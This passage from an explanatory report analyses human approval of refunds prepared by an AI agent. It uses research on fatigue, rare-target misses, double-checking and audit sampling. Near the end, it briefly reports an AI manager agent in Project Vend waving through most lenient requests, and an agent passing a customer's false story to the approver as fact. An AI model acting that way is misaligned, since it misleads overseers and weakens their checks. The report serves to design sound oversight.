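Suppose the shop can identify the riskier half of those refunds, which contains three-quarters of the money in bad refunds. If the approver saw only those 60, the average catch rate would be 49%, and the approver would stop about $353 in bad payments. The shop would prevent more bad payments with half as many reviews and save $120 in wages.

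This works only because the shop removes the safer cases. If it picked 60 refunds at random, they would contain $480 of bad requests, and the approver would stop about $236, less than with all 120. Low-risk cases do harm when they use up attention before riskier ones arrive. An extra review at the end of the day does no harm on this curve, because even a tired approver catches something. The shop could therefore get some of the benefit by putting the riskiest requests first, as long as the others didn't wait too long.

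Turan limits the argument to judgments with no objective answer. Where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan recommends checking the person's and the machine's predictions against it and using whichever predicts better. Refunds involve both kinds of judgment, since the shop can confirm that it already paid a $45 credit but may never learn when the tank cracked.

### When approving is the whole job

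Most of the people in these studies had other work to do. A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is building a program, whereas reviewing requests is a refund approver's full-time job. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing tasks, so full-time approvers may stay more attentive than Anthropic's testers did. Approvers also learn the refund policy well, and the imaginary shop gives them four minutes per case.

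A finance manager who approves refunds from Slack between meetings is more like the developer, as are support staff who approve refunds in between answering customers. Sharing approvals among them can shorten the queue cheaply, but it may also create the conditions in which people stop paying attention to a machine.

A full-time approver faces more repetition, however. At 12 requests an hour, the shop's approver would reach the fiftieth after a little over four hours, in the range where Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands. Nobody knows whether refund approvers' scrutiny declines at a similar rate. Spending four minutes on a file may be less numbing than answering a string of one-line prompts, or it may be more tiring. People can also miss bad requests because they are rare, even when trying hard to find them.

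Evidence of a bad refund can also be harder to find. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were visible in the prompt, so a tester who read it carefully could have stopped them. But a bad refund can look ordinary on the card. The approver may have to open two or three records to find the problem, and a bored approver could skip any of those steps.

Approvers' incentives may matter as much as their fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A shop that judges its approvers by how many cases they close gives them a sensible reason to cut each review from four minutes to 30 seconds, and neither a redesigned card nor a longer break would remove that reason.

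## Why rare bad requests are missed

An approver who is rested and trying hard can still miss bad requests because they are rare. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect matters for refunds because a good agent proposes few bad ones.

### Rare weapons and rare cancers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005, using pictures somewhat like the X-rays that airport baggage screeners see. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, give the results:

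| Share of pictures containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners, who also missed more targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and similar findings for radiologists. In one test, expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set, according to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

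The rarity of each kind of target may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a shop where 2% of requests are bad could see a particular trick, such as claiming for a machine already credited under another order, only once in several thousand requests.

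Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reproduces the summary of an experiment in which the prevalence of targets rose and fell repeatedly over 1,000 pictures. People's willingness to report a target rose and fell with it. Fatigue can't fully explain this pattern, because it would have kept building up. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a separate problem from the decline over a session in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

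### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates two influences on the catch rate. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes bad cases from good ones. The criterion is how suspicious a case must look before the person acts on it.

Suppose we score how suspicious each refund request looks to the approver. Scores for good requests average 0 and scores for bad ones average S, which is called the sensitivity. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The approver refuses every request that scores above a cutoff, called the criterion. If the criterion is lowered, the approver catches more bad requests but also refuses more good ones. The approver can reduce both errors when sensitivity is higher.

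The best criterion depends on the prevalence, p, and on how many times as much a missed bad request costs as a wrong refusal, k. Bad requests produce a score of x more often than good ones do by a factor of e^(S × x − S² ÷ 2). The approver should refuse when the expected loss from paying is greater than the expected loss from refusing:

k × p × e^(S × x − S² ÷ 2) > 1 − p

Solving for x gives the best criterion:

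x = S ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ (k × p)] ÷ S

Suppose an approver has a sensitivity of 2 and the two kinds of error are equally serious. If half of all requests are bad, the best criterion is 1, halfway between the averages for good and bad requests. The approver then catches 84% of bad requests and refuses 16% of good ones. If only 2% of requests are bad, the best criterion rises to 2.95, and the approver catches only 17% of the bad ones. The evidence in each file is as good as before, but there are now 49 good requests for every bad one, so even a request that looks as suspicious as the average bad one has only a 13% chance of being bad.

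If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrong refusal, the best criterion falls to 1.45. At that criterion, the approver catches 71% of bad requests and wrongly refuses about 7% of good ones.

Research on visual search broadly supports this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true increase in the evidence people needed may be smaller.

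The imaginary shop loses $300 after recoveries when it pays a bad $400 request and $50 when it wrongly refuses a good one, so a miss costs six times as much as a wrong refusal. The table shows what the shop would lose on its 120 daily refunds above $200 if the approver used the best criterion for each value of k.

| Cost of a miss, as the approver sees it | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused | Shop's daily loss from both errors |
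|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong refusal | 17% | 0.2% | $606 |
| Six times as much | 48% | 2.0% | $493 |
| 20 times as much | 71% | 7.4% | $643 |

The middle row almost matches the 50% catch rate and 2% wrong-refusal rate in the break-even examples. An approver who misses half of the bad requests may therefore be doing what the shop should want. An approver who catches 71% would refuse nearly nine good customers a day to stop fewer than two bad requests, and the shop would lose more than with an approver who catches 17%.

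If the shop paid everything without review, it would lose $720 a day. The approver in the middle row saves $227 of that but costs $240 in wages, which is another reason to review only the larger refunds in this band.

Approvers may face different consequences from the shop, because only refusals bring complaints. If they treat approving a bad request and refusing a good one as equally bad, missing 83% of bad requests is rational. Telling them to be more careful doesn't change those consequences. The shop could instead tell approvers how much each error costs and judge them on both.

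Incentives seem to have some effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but prevalence influenced people more than reward did.

Clearer records would help reviewers more than a change of attitude would. If the records raised sensitivity from 2 to 3, a reviewer using the best criterion for the shop's costs would catch 79% of bad requests and refuse only 1.4% of good ones.

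### Giving up the search early

An approver has to judge the evidence and also decide when to stop looking for more. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which searchers have a second threshold, for how long they will search before concluding that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

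An approver may stop after opening the order and the photograph, without opening the earlier refunds. In the coffee machine case, they would then never see the $45 credit, however good their judgment.

An approver can also have good reason to stop before reading the whole file. Suppose the file has four records, each takes a minute to read, and the evidence against a bad request is equally likely to be in any of them. If 2% of requests are bad and the first three records look fine, there is a 0.5% chance that the fourth contains the problem. Reading the fourth record saves an average of $1.52 on a $400 refund and costs 50 cents of the approver's time. If only 0.5% of requests are bad, reading it saves an average of 38 cents, which is less than it costs, so the approver should stop.

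A machine reviewer may behave similarly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that checked financial briefs written by another AI and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. When the model had the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. A shop that replaced its human approver with a second model might therefore still get less checking when bad requests were rare.

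Forcing people to slow down has worked poorly. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them live which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Disabling the approval button for a minute would make customers wait longer and might not make the approver read more of the file.

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. When only 2% of searches contained a tool, people who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of the tools, while those who could missed 10%. The people who could make corrections had noticed many of the tools just after answering "absent".

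Participants in that experiment answered in less than three seconds on average, so such slips are probably rarer in a four-minute review, but they could be common among approvers who click through cards. The shop could hold each approved refund for five minutes and let the approver cancel it, which would add no review time.

Mind wandering is another possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to answer "absent", so they don't seem to have been trying to save time. The researchers didn't control when minds wandered, and each person did 1,420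 nearly identical searches. But if the finding holds for refunds, more varied work might help approvers in a way that incentives wouldn't.

### When a better agent makes bad requests rarer

A firm that improves its agent, or adds a filter that blocks obvious fraud, leaves fewer bad requests for the approver to find. The signal detection example shows how the catch rate could then fall, even though the sensitivity is still 2 and a miss still costs six times as much as a wrong refusal.

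| Prevalence | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 77% | 10% |
| 2% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 0.3% |

The break-even table treated the prevalence of bad requests and the approver's catch rate as independent, but the catch rate will probably fall as bad requests become rarer. The value of the approver's work would then fall faster than the number of bad requests. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the approver would save the shop about $23 a day on refunds above $200, after allowing for wrong refusals, but would still cost $240 a day.

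The shop is still better off with the improved agent, because the approver misses about 0.5 bad requests a day at 0.5% prevalence, compared with about 1.2 at 2%. However, the approver no longer catches half of the agent's bad requests.

The remaining bad requests may also be harder to recognise, because the filter has removed the obvious ones. If sensitivity also fell to 1.5, the approver would catch only 6% of them at a prevalence of 0.5%.

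A system that chooses which cases a person sees can instead make rare cases much more common in that person's queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide the easy cases themselves and pass the hard ones to a person. They tested three such methods on chest X-rays, where images of the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. The methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare class when they passed on roughly a tenth of all cases.

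In the fatigue example, the shop sent the approver only the riskier half of its refunds above $200. If that half contained three-quarters of the bad requests, their share of the queue would rise from 2% to 3% and the best catch rate from 48% to 56%. This assumes that bad requests are as easy to recognise in the riskier half as in the whole set.

Pesenti and colleagues then tested how the mix of cases affects people. They asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some saw an even mix, and others saw a set in which 90% belonged to one class. People did worse on the common class, whereas the low-prevalence effect would lead them to miss the rare one. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies correctly classified 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% in the even mix, and 86% of the rare non-smooth ones.

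The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. People did make more mistaken switches after longer runs, though this analysis was exploratory. A refund reviewer making the equivalent error would refuse a good request because the last 40 were good.

Participants received no feedback, and nobody told them the true mix. An approver who has handled refunds for months knows that nearly all are good, so the usual low-prevalence effect seems more likely. A new approver who has just finished a training course full of fraud cases might make the galaxy sorters' mistake. The shop can guard against that by telling new approvers how rare bad requests are.

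### From pictures to case files

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. In some categorization tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen the category to include milder examples as clear ones become rarer.

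Refund approvers seldom learn whether they were right, and "suspicious" is less clearly defined than "gun". As serious abuse became rarer, an approver might start refusing customers over small oddities, such as a slightly late complaint. The shop would then wrongly refuse more customers rather than miss more bad requests. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain for refunds than the research on baggage suggests.

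The tasks also differ in more basic ways. In most of the experiments, people see a picture for a few seconds, and it either contains a target or doesn't. An approver reads several records over several minutes, can ask the customer a question, and may still lack the fact that would decide the case. Rarity can affect judgments about text too, since people fall for a larger share of malicious emails when such emails are rare. But the miss rates from these experiments don't predict the miss rate for refunds, and the sensitivity of 2 is only an assumption. A shop would have to estimate its own approvers' sensitivity from cases with known answers.

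### Majority votes and probability estimates

A firm that asks several people to review each case and follows the majority can miss more rare cases than a single reviewer would. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students missed more.

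If each person is right with probability q, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. At 48.9%, the majority would be right 48.4% of the time. Voting makes the more common answer even more likely to win, and when bad cases are rare, most people may say that a bad case is fine. If any one approver can refuse a payment, only one of them has to recognize a bad case to stop it.

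Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% were cancerous. Users also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the unlabelled ones, and received feedback on those. For some users, 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, and for others 50%.

When 20% of the images in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. Feedback with 50% cancerous images reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. The users had apparently lowered their criterion for calling a cell cancerous to suit the feedback, though the unlabelled images hadn't changed.

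Half of the groups gave a probability instead of a yes or no. This helped when the researchers averaged nine people's answers, because a "no" vote counts the same whether the person is certain there is no cancer or thinks there is a 40% chance of it. With the 20% feedback, the averaged votes missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the averaged probabilities missed fewer.

The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the images with known answers. If P is the stated probability, the corrected probability P′ satisfies

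ln[P′ ÷ (1 − P′)] = α × ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] + β

Here α stretches or compresses the estimates, and β shifts them all up or down. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.1, the formula triples the odds, so a stated 25% becomes about 50%.

In the 20% group, correcting each person separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%. Also correcting the group's average reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Each person had seen relatively few known answers, so the group's combined answers gave a more stable basis for the correction.

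The whole method would be too expensive for a shop, because nine reviews would cost $18 per refund and stopping every bad $400 request would save only $6 on average. But a single approver could still estimate the probability that a request is bad, and the shop could use its own costs to decide whether to refuse it. As with unanswered requests, the shop should refuse a $400 request if that probability is above one in seven. An approver who would normally approve anything "probably fine" might pass a request with a 30% chance of being bad, but the shop would refuse it under this rule. The estimates must be reasonably accurate, so the shop should first test approvers on cases whose answers it knows.

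### Practice cases with known answers

Bursts of practice can also change what people expect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only a burst of pictures with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but it also increased false alarms.

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 practice pictures with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, whether the practice pictures came in a burst or were scattered through the search. False alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that practice worked by making targets seem more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling those in the practice pictures. Practice on faked photographs may therefore do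 little to help an approver notice duplicate credits.

Adding practice cases with known answers isn't always the best way to catch rare bad requests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such cases to breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Training with too many bad examples can also make people too suspicious. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on X-rays of bags, then tested them on new weapons that appeared in 20% of bags. Students who had trained only on bags with weapons wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless bags. Those who had trained on an even mix of bags with and without weapons flagged 19%, and those who had trained with weapons in 20% of bags flagged 2%. A refund course should therefore include plenty of odd-looking requests that the shop ought to pay.

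Suppose the shop gave its approver ten practice cases a day, with feedback and with payment blocked. At four minutes each, the cases would cost $20 a day, and the catch rate would have to rise by about three percentage points to cover that. If practice also raised wrong refusals by one point, the shop would lose another $59 a day, and the catch rate would have to rise by about 11 points in total. The approver should do the practice cases when the queue is empty, because if a single approver did them while customers waited, the average wait would rise from 16 minutes to about 26.

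## What manager overrides and two-person checks show

If an approver misses half of the bad requests, a firm might consider adding a second approver. The first approver is already a second check on the agent, like the controls that shops, accounts departments and banks have used for decades. Some of those controls have failed publicly, and hospital researchers have measured how well a similar one works.

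### The older controls

| Control | Who prepares | Who checks | What the checker sees | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund override at the till | Cashier | Shift manager | The customer, the goods and the receipt | Cashiers who invent refunds |
| Separation of duties in accounting | Clerk who enters an invoice | Someone else who authorises payment | The order, the delivery note and the invoice | Embezzlement |
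| Maker-checker release in a bank | Payments clerk | Another bank employee | The payment on a screen and the customer's instruction | Theft and typing errors |
| Approval of an agent's refund | AI agent | Approver | The approval card and any records the approver opens | Dishonest customers and mistakes by the agent |

A cashier with full control of a till can enter a refund for goods that nobody returned and pocket the cash. Many shops therefore program the till to require a manager's code or card for refunds above a set amount. The manager comes over, looks at the goods and the receipt, and can question the customer, and a cashier would struggle to fake all three.

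A manager override does little if the manager doesn't examine the refund. On a busy Saturday, a manager might lend the override code to a cashier, or enter it without looking at the goods. The till then records two people for a refund that only one of them examined. There are few public figures on how often this happens or how often managers refuse. A firm would create the same problem as a shared code if it let its AI agent use an approver's login.

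Accountants divide the work of paying a supplier among several people. A clerk enters the supplier's invoice, a colleague authorises payment after comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and someone else compares the books with the bank statement. A clerk who invents a supplier can then succeed only if a colleague helps or checks carelessly.

In a strong form of maker-checker control, a bank's checker retypes the amount from the customer's instruction without seeing the maker's figure, and the software releases the payment only if the two figures match. In a weaker form, the checker looks at the maker's entry and clicks to approve it. Most approval cards for agents resemble the weaker form because they show the approver what the agent proposes.

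### How much a second approver adds

Suppose two approvers have catch rates of d₁ and d₂, and either of them can refuse a refund. If they judge independently, a bad request gets through only when both miss it, so together they stop

1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

of the bad requests. Two approvers who each catch 50% would stop 75%. But if the second approver always follows the first, they stop only 50%, and the shop pays for two reviews to get the benefit of one.

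Two approvers can also make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Suppose half of the bad requests are easy to spot, and each approver catches 90% of them. The other half are hard to spot, and each approver catches only 10%. Each approver catches 50% of the bad requests overall, but they tend to miss the same ones.

| How the two approvers work | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|
| They judge independently, and all cases are equally hard | 75% |
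| The second follows the first in half of the cases | 62.5% |
| They judge separately, but half of the cases are easy and half are hard | 59% |
| The second always follows the first | 50% |

Keeping the approvers apart would not help with the hard cases. They would need new evidence, such as a call to the warehouse.

A second review also has to pay for itself. Suppose the second approver sees only the requests that the first one passed, and judges them afresh. The first approver has removed half of the bad requests, so their share falls from 2% to about 1%. With the earlier figures for delay, wrong refusals and recovery, the break-even amount for the second review is about $900, roughly twice the $463 for the first.

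Second reviews of the imaginary shop's refunds above $200 would cost about $233 a day in wages and prevent about $180 a day in bad payments. The shop would lose money on them even before counting the good customers the second approver would turn away. The low-prevalence effect would probably make the real saving smaller. If the second approver always follows the first, no refund is large enough to justify a second review.

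### Two mistakes at Citi

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Courthouse News reports that the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the loan three years early. The lenders received about $900 million.

Three people at Citibank had approved the interest payment on Revlon's loan. According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, the bank's procedure required a maker to enter the payment, a checker to review it and a more senior approver to release it. To pay the interest, the staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account by changing three settings on the screen. They changed only one, and all three people believed that was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the interest was supposed to leave, and the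 warning didn't give an amount.

If three people each independently missed 10% of errors, one error in 1,000 would get past all three. But if all three share a misunderstanding about the software, the second and third checks add almost nothing. A screen that showed the total leaving the bank beside the expected $7.8 million would probably have helped more than a fourth check.

Some lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked, but others refused, and a judge sided with those that refused in February 2021. An appeals court vacated that decision in September 2022, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022). Citibank knew who had the money and could pay for two years of litigation. A shop trying to recover $400 from a customer would usually give up much sooner.

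The second mistake happened in April 2024, when Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

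The first two employees had dealt with the transaction itself, but the third found the error by looking at the balances, which showed its effect on the bank. Citi also had a limit that didn't depend on anyone's attention. In a statement quoted by The Independent, the bank said that a payment of that size could not have gone out, and that the error concerned two of its own ledger accounts.

We can't estimate from these cases how often maker-checker controls fail, because nobody reports the typing errors that checkers correct. But the cases show that several signatures can depend on one person's judgment, even at a large bank with a lot to lose.

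### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers can watch nurses and count mistakes. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information beforehand, such as "This should be five millilitres."

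*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces double-checking in hospitals to the US in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses. The nurses almost always brought in a colleague, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. About 93% were primed, meaning the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check.

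The required two-nurse checks made no measurable difference to error rates. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses had checked and 71 when they hadn't. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. If a shop's second approver judged independently 1% of the time and otherwise followed the first, two approvers who would each catch 50% of bad requests on their own would together stop 50.25%.

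Results were better when nurses could choose whether to get a second check. For medicines that didn't require one, nurses asked for it about a quarter of the time, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience, interruptions and other factors. Nearly all of these voluntary checks were primed too, so priming can't fully explain why the required ones failed. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, and then listened to the answer. Approvers could likewise refer only the refunds they doubt to a colleague, although that wouldn't catch a bad request that looks routine.

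Nurses had practical reasons for not checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the shared check as "performative at best". Staff were short of time and often knew both the patient and the medicine. One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

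Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A support worker might also hesitate to overrule a finance manager. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed double-check doesn't show that the check was independent, so two names in an approval log don't establish that two people reviewed a refund independently.

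Westbrook's team also tested independent checks directly, in a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines in a simulated ward where the researchers had planted errors. The nurses sometimes checked alone and sometimes double-checked independently. The last column below applies the earlier formula to the results for nurses checking alone.

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by double-checking | Expected from two equally good, independent checkers |
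|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Independent checks helped overall, but only about half as much as the formula predicts. For experienced nurses, the improvement was close to the prediction. Less experienced nurses did no better with a second check. Their results appeared to get worse, but that could be due to chance. Each set of medicines took about five minutes longer, and nurses told the researchers that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

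*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested double-checking in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks. Double-checking seemed to help, but most pairs who did it still missed the error.

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that dropped most of its compulsory double-checks. Rates of errors and harm were no different afterwards. The unit relied on reported errors, so it could have missed mistakes that a nurse working alone never noticed but a second nurse would have caught.

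Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) takes a different view. It accepts that hospitals overuse double-checks and often perform them badly, but it supports selective use of properly independent ones. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to say whether double-checks reduce errors or harm.

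Errors were common on the Sydney wards, so a second nurse had many chances to find one, whereas a second approver may review 100 refunds without seeing a bad one. But independent checks should be easier to arrange for refunds, because a shop can put a refund in a second approver's queue and hide the first decision, while a nurse often has to interrupt a colleague who is caring for another patient.

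### Working less because someone else will check

People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call "social loafing". In Westbrook's trial, nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checkers seem to have relaxed because a colleague would check after them.

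*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the monitoring with a partner, all while doing other tasks. Those who expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

A 25% fall would reduce each approver's catch rate in the example from 50% to 37.5%. If the two still judged independently, together they would stop 61% of bad requests, compared with 50% for one approver working alone. Each one's catch rate would have to fall to about 29% before the pair did no better than one approver alone. The pairs in the experiment did worse than this arithmetic suggests, perhaps because partners missed the same failures, or because people working alone already found most of the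 failures.

In the same experiment, when people with partners expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. A shop with two approvers should therefore judge each one's decisions separately and tell them so. If it reports only how many bad payments the pair missed, each can assume the other was responsible.

People may also relax when a machine has gone first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected. The people who worked with the robot did about 20% worse, according to Pinker, in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*

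If an automated fraud filter had the same effect on a refund approver, a catch rate of 50% would fall to 40%. If the filter stopped half of the bad requests and the approver caught 40% of the rest, together they would still stop 70%. The shop should keep the filter, but it shouldn't expect the 75% it would calculate from testing the filter and the approver separately.

### What changes when an agent prepares the refund

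Much of the value of a manager's override may come from deterring false refunds by cashiers. A cashier who expects the manager to inspect the goods knows that inventing a return could get them fired. An AI agent doesn't fear dismissal, so the prospect of a review won't make it more honest or careful. Requiring two people to complete a refund also forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. But a dishonest customer only needs to convince the agent, which may then repeat the customer's story to the approver as fact.

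A cashier can also give the manager a misleading reason for a refund, but the manager can inspect the coffee machine on the counter. A person approving an agent's refund may have only a photograph and the agent's case for paying. Stripe lets the software that requested a refund attach a justification. By the hospital definition, an approver who reads that justification before the records is making a primed check. A check made with the approval card that hides the agent's recommendation is closer to an independent one.

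Separate logins don't guarantee independent judgment either. Stripe allows approval rules for agents even on an account with only one user, because it treats the agent's key as independent of the administrator. This stops the agent from paying by itself. But if the owner wrote the agent's instructions and misunderstood the law on returns, the owner will probably approve the resulting mistakes.

A second AI model could check every refund cheaply, including those below the approval threshold, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent, with a second agent added as its manager. The manager denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many (roughly 89% of the total). Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers may have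 received some of the same money in another form. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they had many of the same blind spots. The company didn't report how many requests deserved refusal, so the share of those that the manager caught is unknown. Claude Code's automated check of commands suggests that a model can be a useful checker. For refunds, a firm should probably choose a different model from the agent's, give it the order records instead of the agent's argument, and test how often the two make the same mistake.

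The older controls also rely on mistakes happening one at a time. A cashier who misunderstands the returns policy makes errors at one till, but an agent can repeat the same error in thousands of conversations. If the shop's agent wrongly included a $5 delivery charge in every refund, the shop would lose $10,000 a day, nearly four times the value of its ordinary bad requests.

The approver would see 120 of those refunds. Even with a 5% chance of noticing the charge in each one, they would almost certainly notice it at least once during the day. But an approver who shared the agent's misunderstanding, as Citibank's three employees shared one with each other, could miss it all 120 times.

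An approver who spots the charge and corrects only that refund saves the shop $5. The approver therefore needs a way to report a repeated error, and someone on duty needs the authority to pause the agent while the shop fixes the error.

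## Checking a sample after payment

The imaginary shop's approver sees 120 refunds a day, and nobody looks at the other 1,880. A post-payment audit can include any of these refunds once they are paid, because the auditor samples from everything the shop has paid. Customers already have their money, so the audit doesn't delay them. But it comes too late to stop a bad payment, and the shop will usually recover only part of the loss.

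An auditor can spend longer on each case than an approver, since no customer is waiting. They can phone the warehouse or read through the customer's orders from the past year. They may also have evidence that didn't exist when the agent paid. Two weeks after refunding $400 for a coffee machine, the shop knows whether the machine came back and whether the customer has also disputed the charge with a bank. But waiting for this evidence gives the agent more time to repeat a mistake, so the shop could audit some refunds the next morning for the agent's errors and others later for dishonest claims.

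### Choosing the sample

In a simple random sample, every refund has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad refunds in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all refunds.

A shop may prefer to check the refunds it thinks are most likely to be wrong. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at a US bank regulator, calls this judgmental sampling. Examiners may use it to find specific problems but not to estimate an overall error rate. In one of the handbook's examples, they pick 24 out of 100 troubled loans and find that the bank has misclassified five, or 21%. Four of the five are the riskiest loans in the whole group, and only one of the other 20 is misclassified. The bank's overall error rate is therefore probably well below 21%.

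Risk-weighted sampling can find bad refunds and still give a fair estimate of how many there are in total. Riskier refunds are more likely to be selected, but every refund has some known chance. Suppose the shop audits a random half of the refunds to new accounts with several claims and a random 5% of all others. In the estimate, each bad refund found in the first group counts as two, and each one found in the second counts as 20.

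The chance of selection can also depend on the refund amount. If the shop checked 200 refunds a day, with each refund's chance of selection proportional to its amount, it would check about 4% of refunds under $50 and 61% of those above $200. The sample would contain about $760 of bad refunds, compared with $262 in a simple random sample of 200.

Stratified sampling divides the refunds into groups and takes a set number from each, so that no group goes unchecked by chance. The shop could group refunds by size, by product, or by the version of the agent that paid them. If it divided its 200 checks in proportion to the number of refunds in each size band, it would audit 140 refunds under $50, 48 between $50 and $200, and 12 above $200. Twelve are too few to conclude much about large refunds, and the OCC advises examiners who want a separate conclusion about a group to draw a full sample from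 it.

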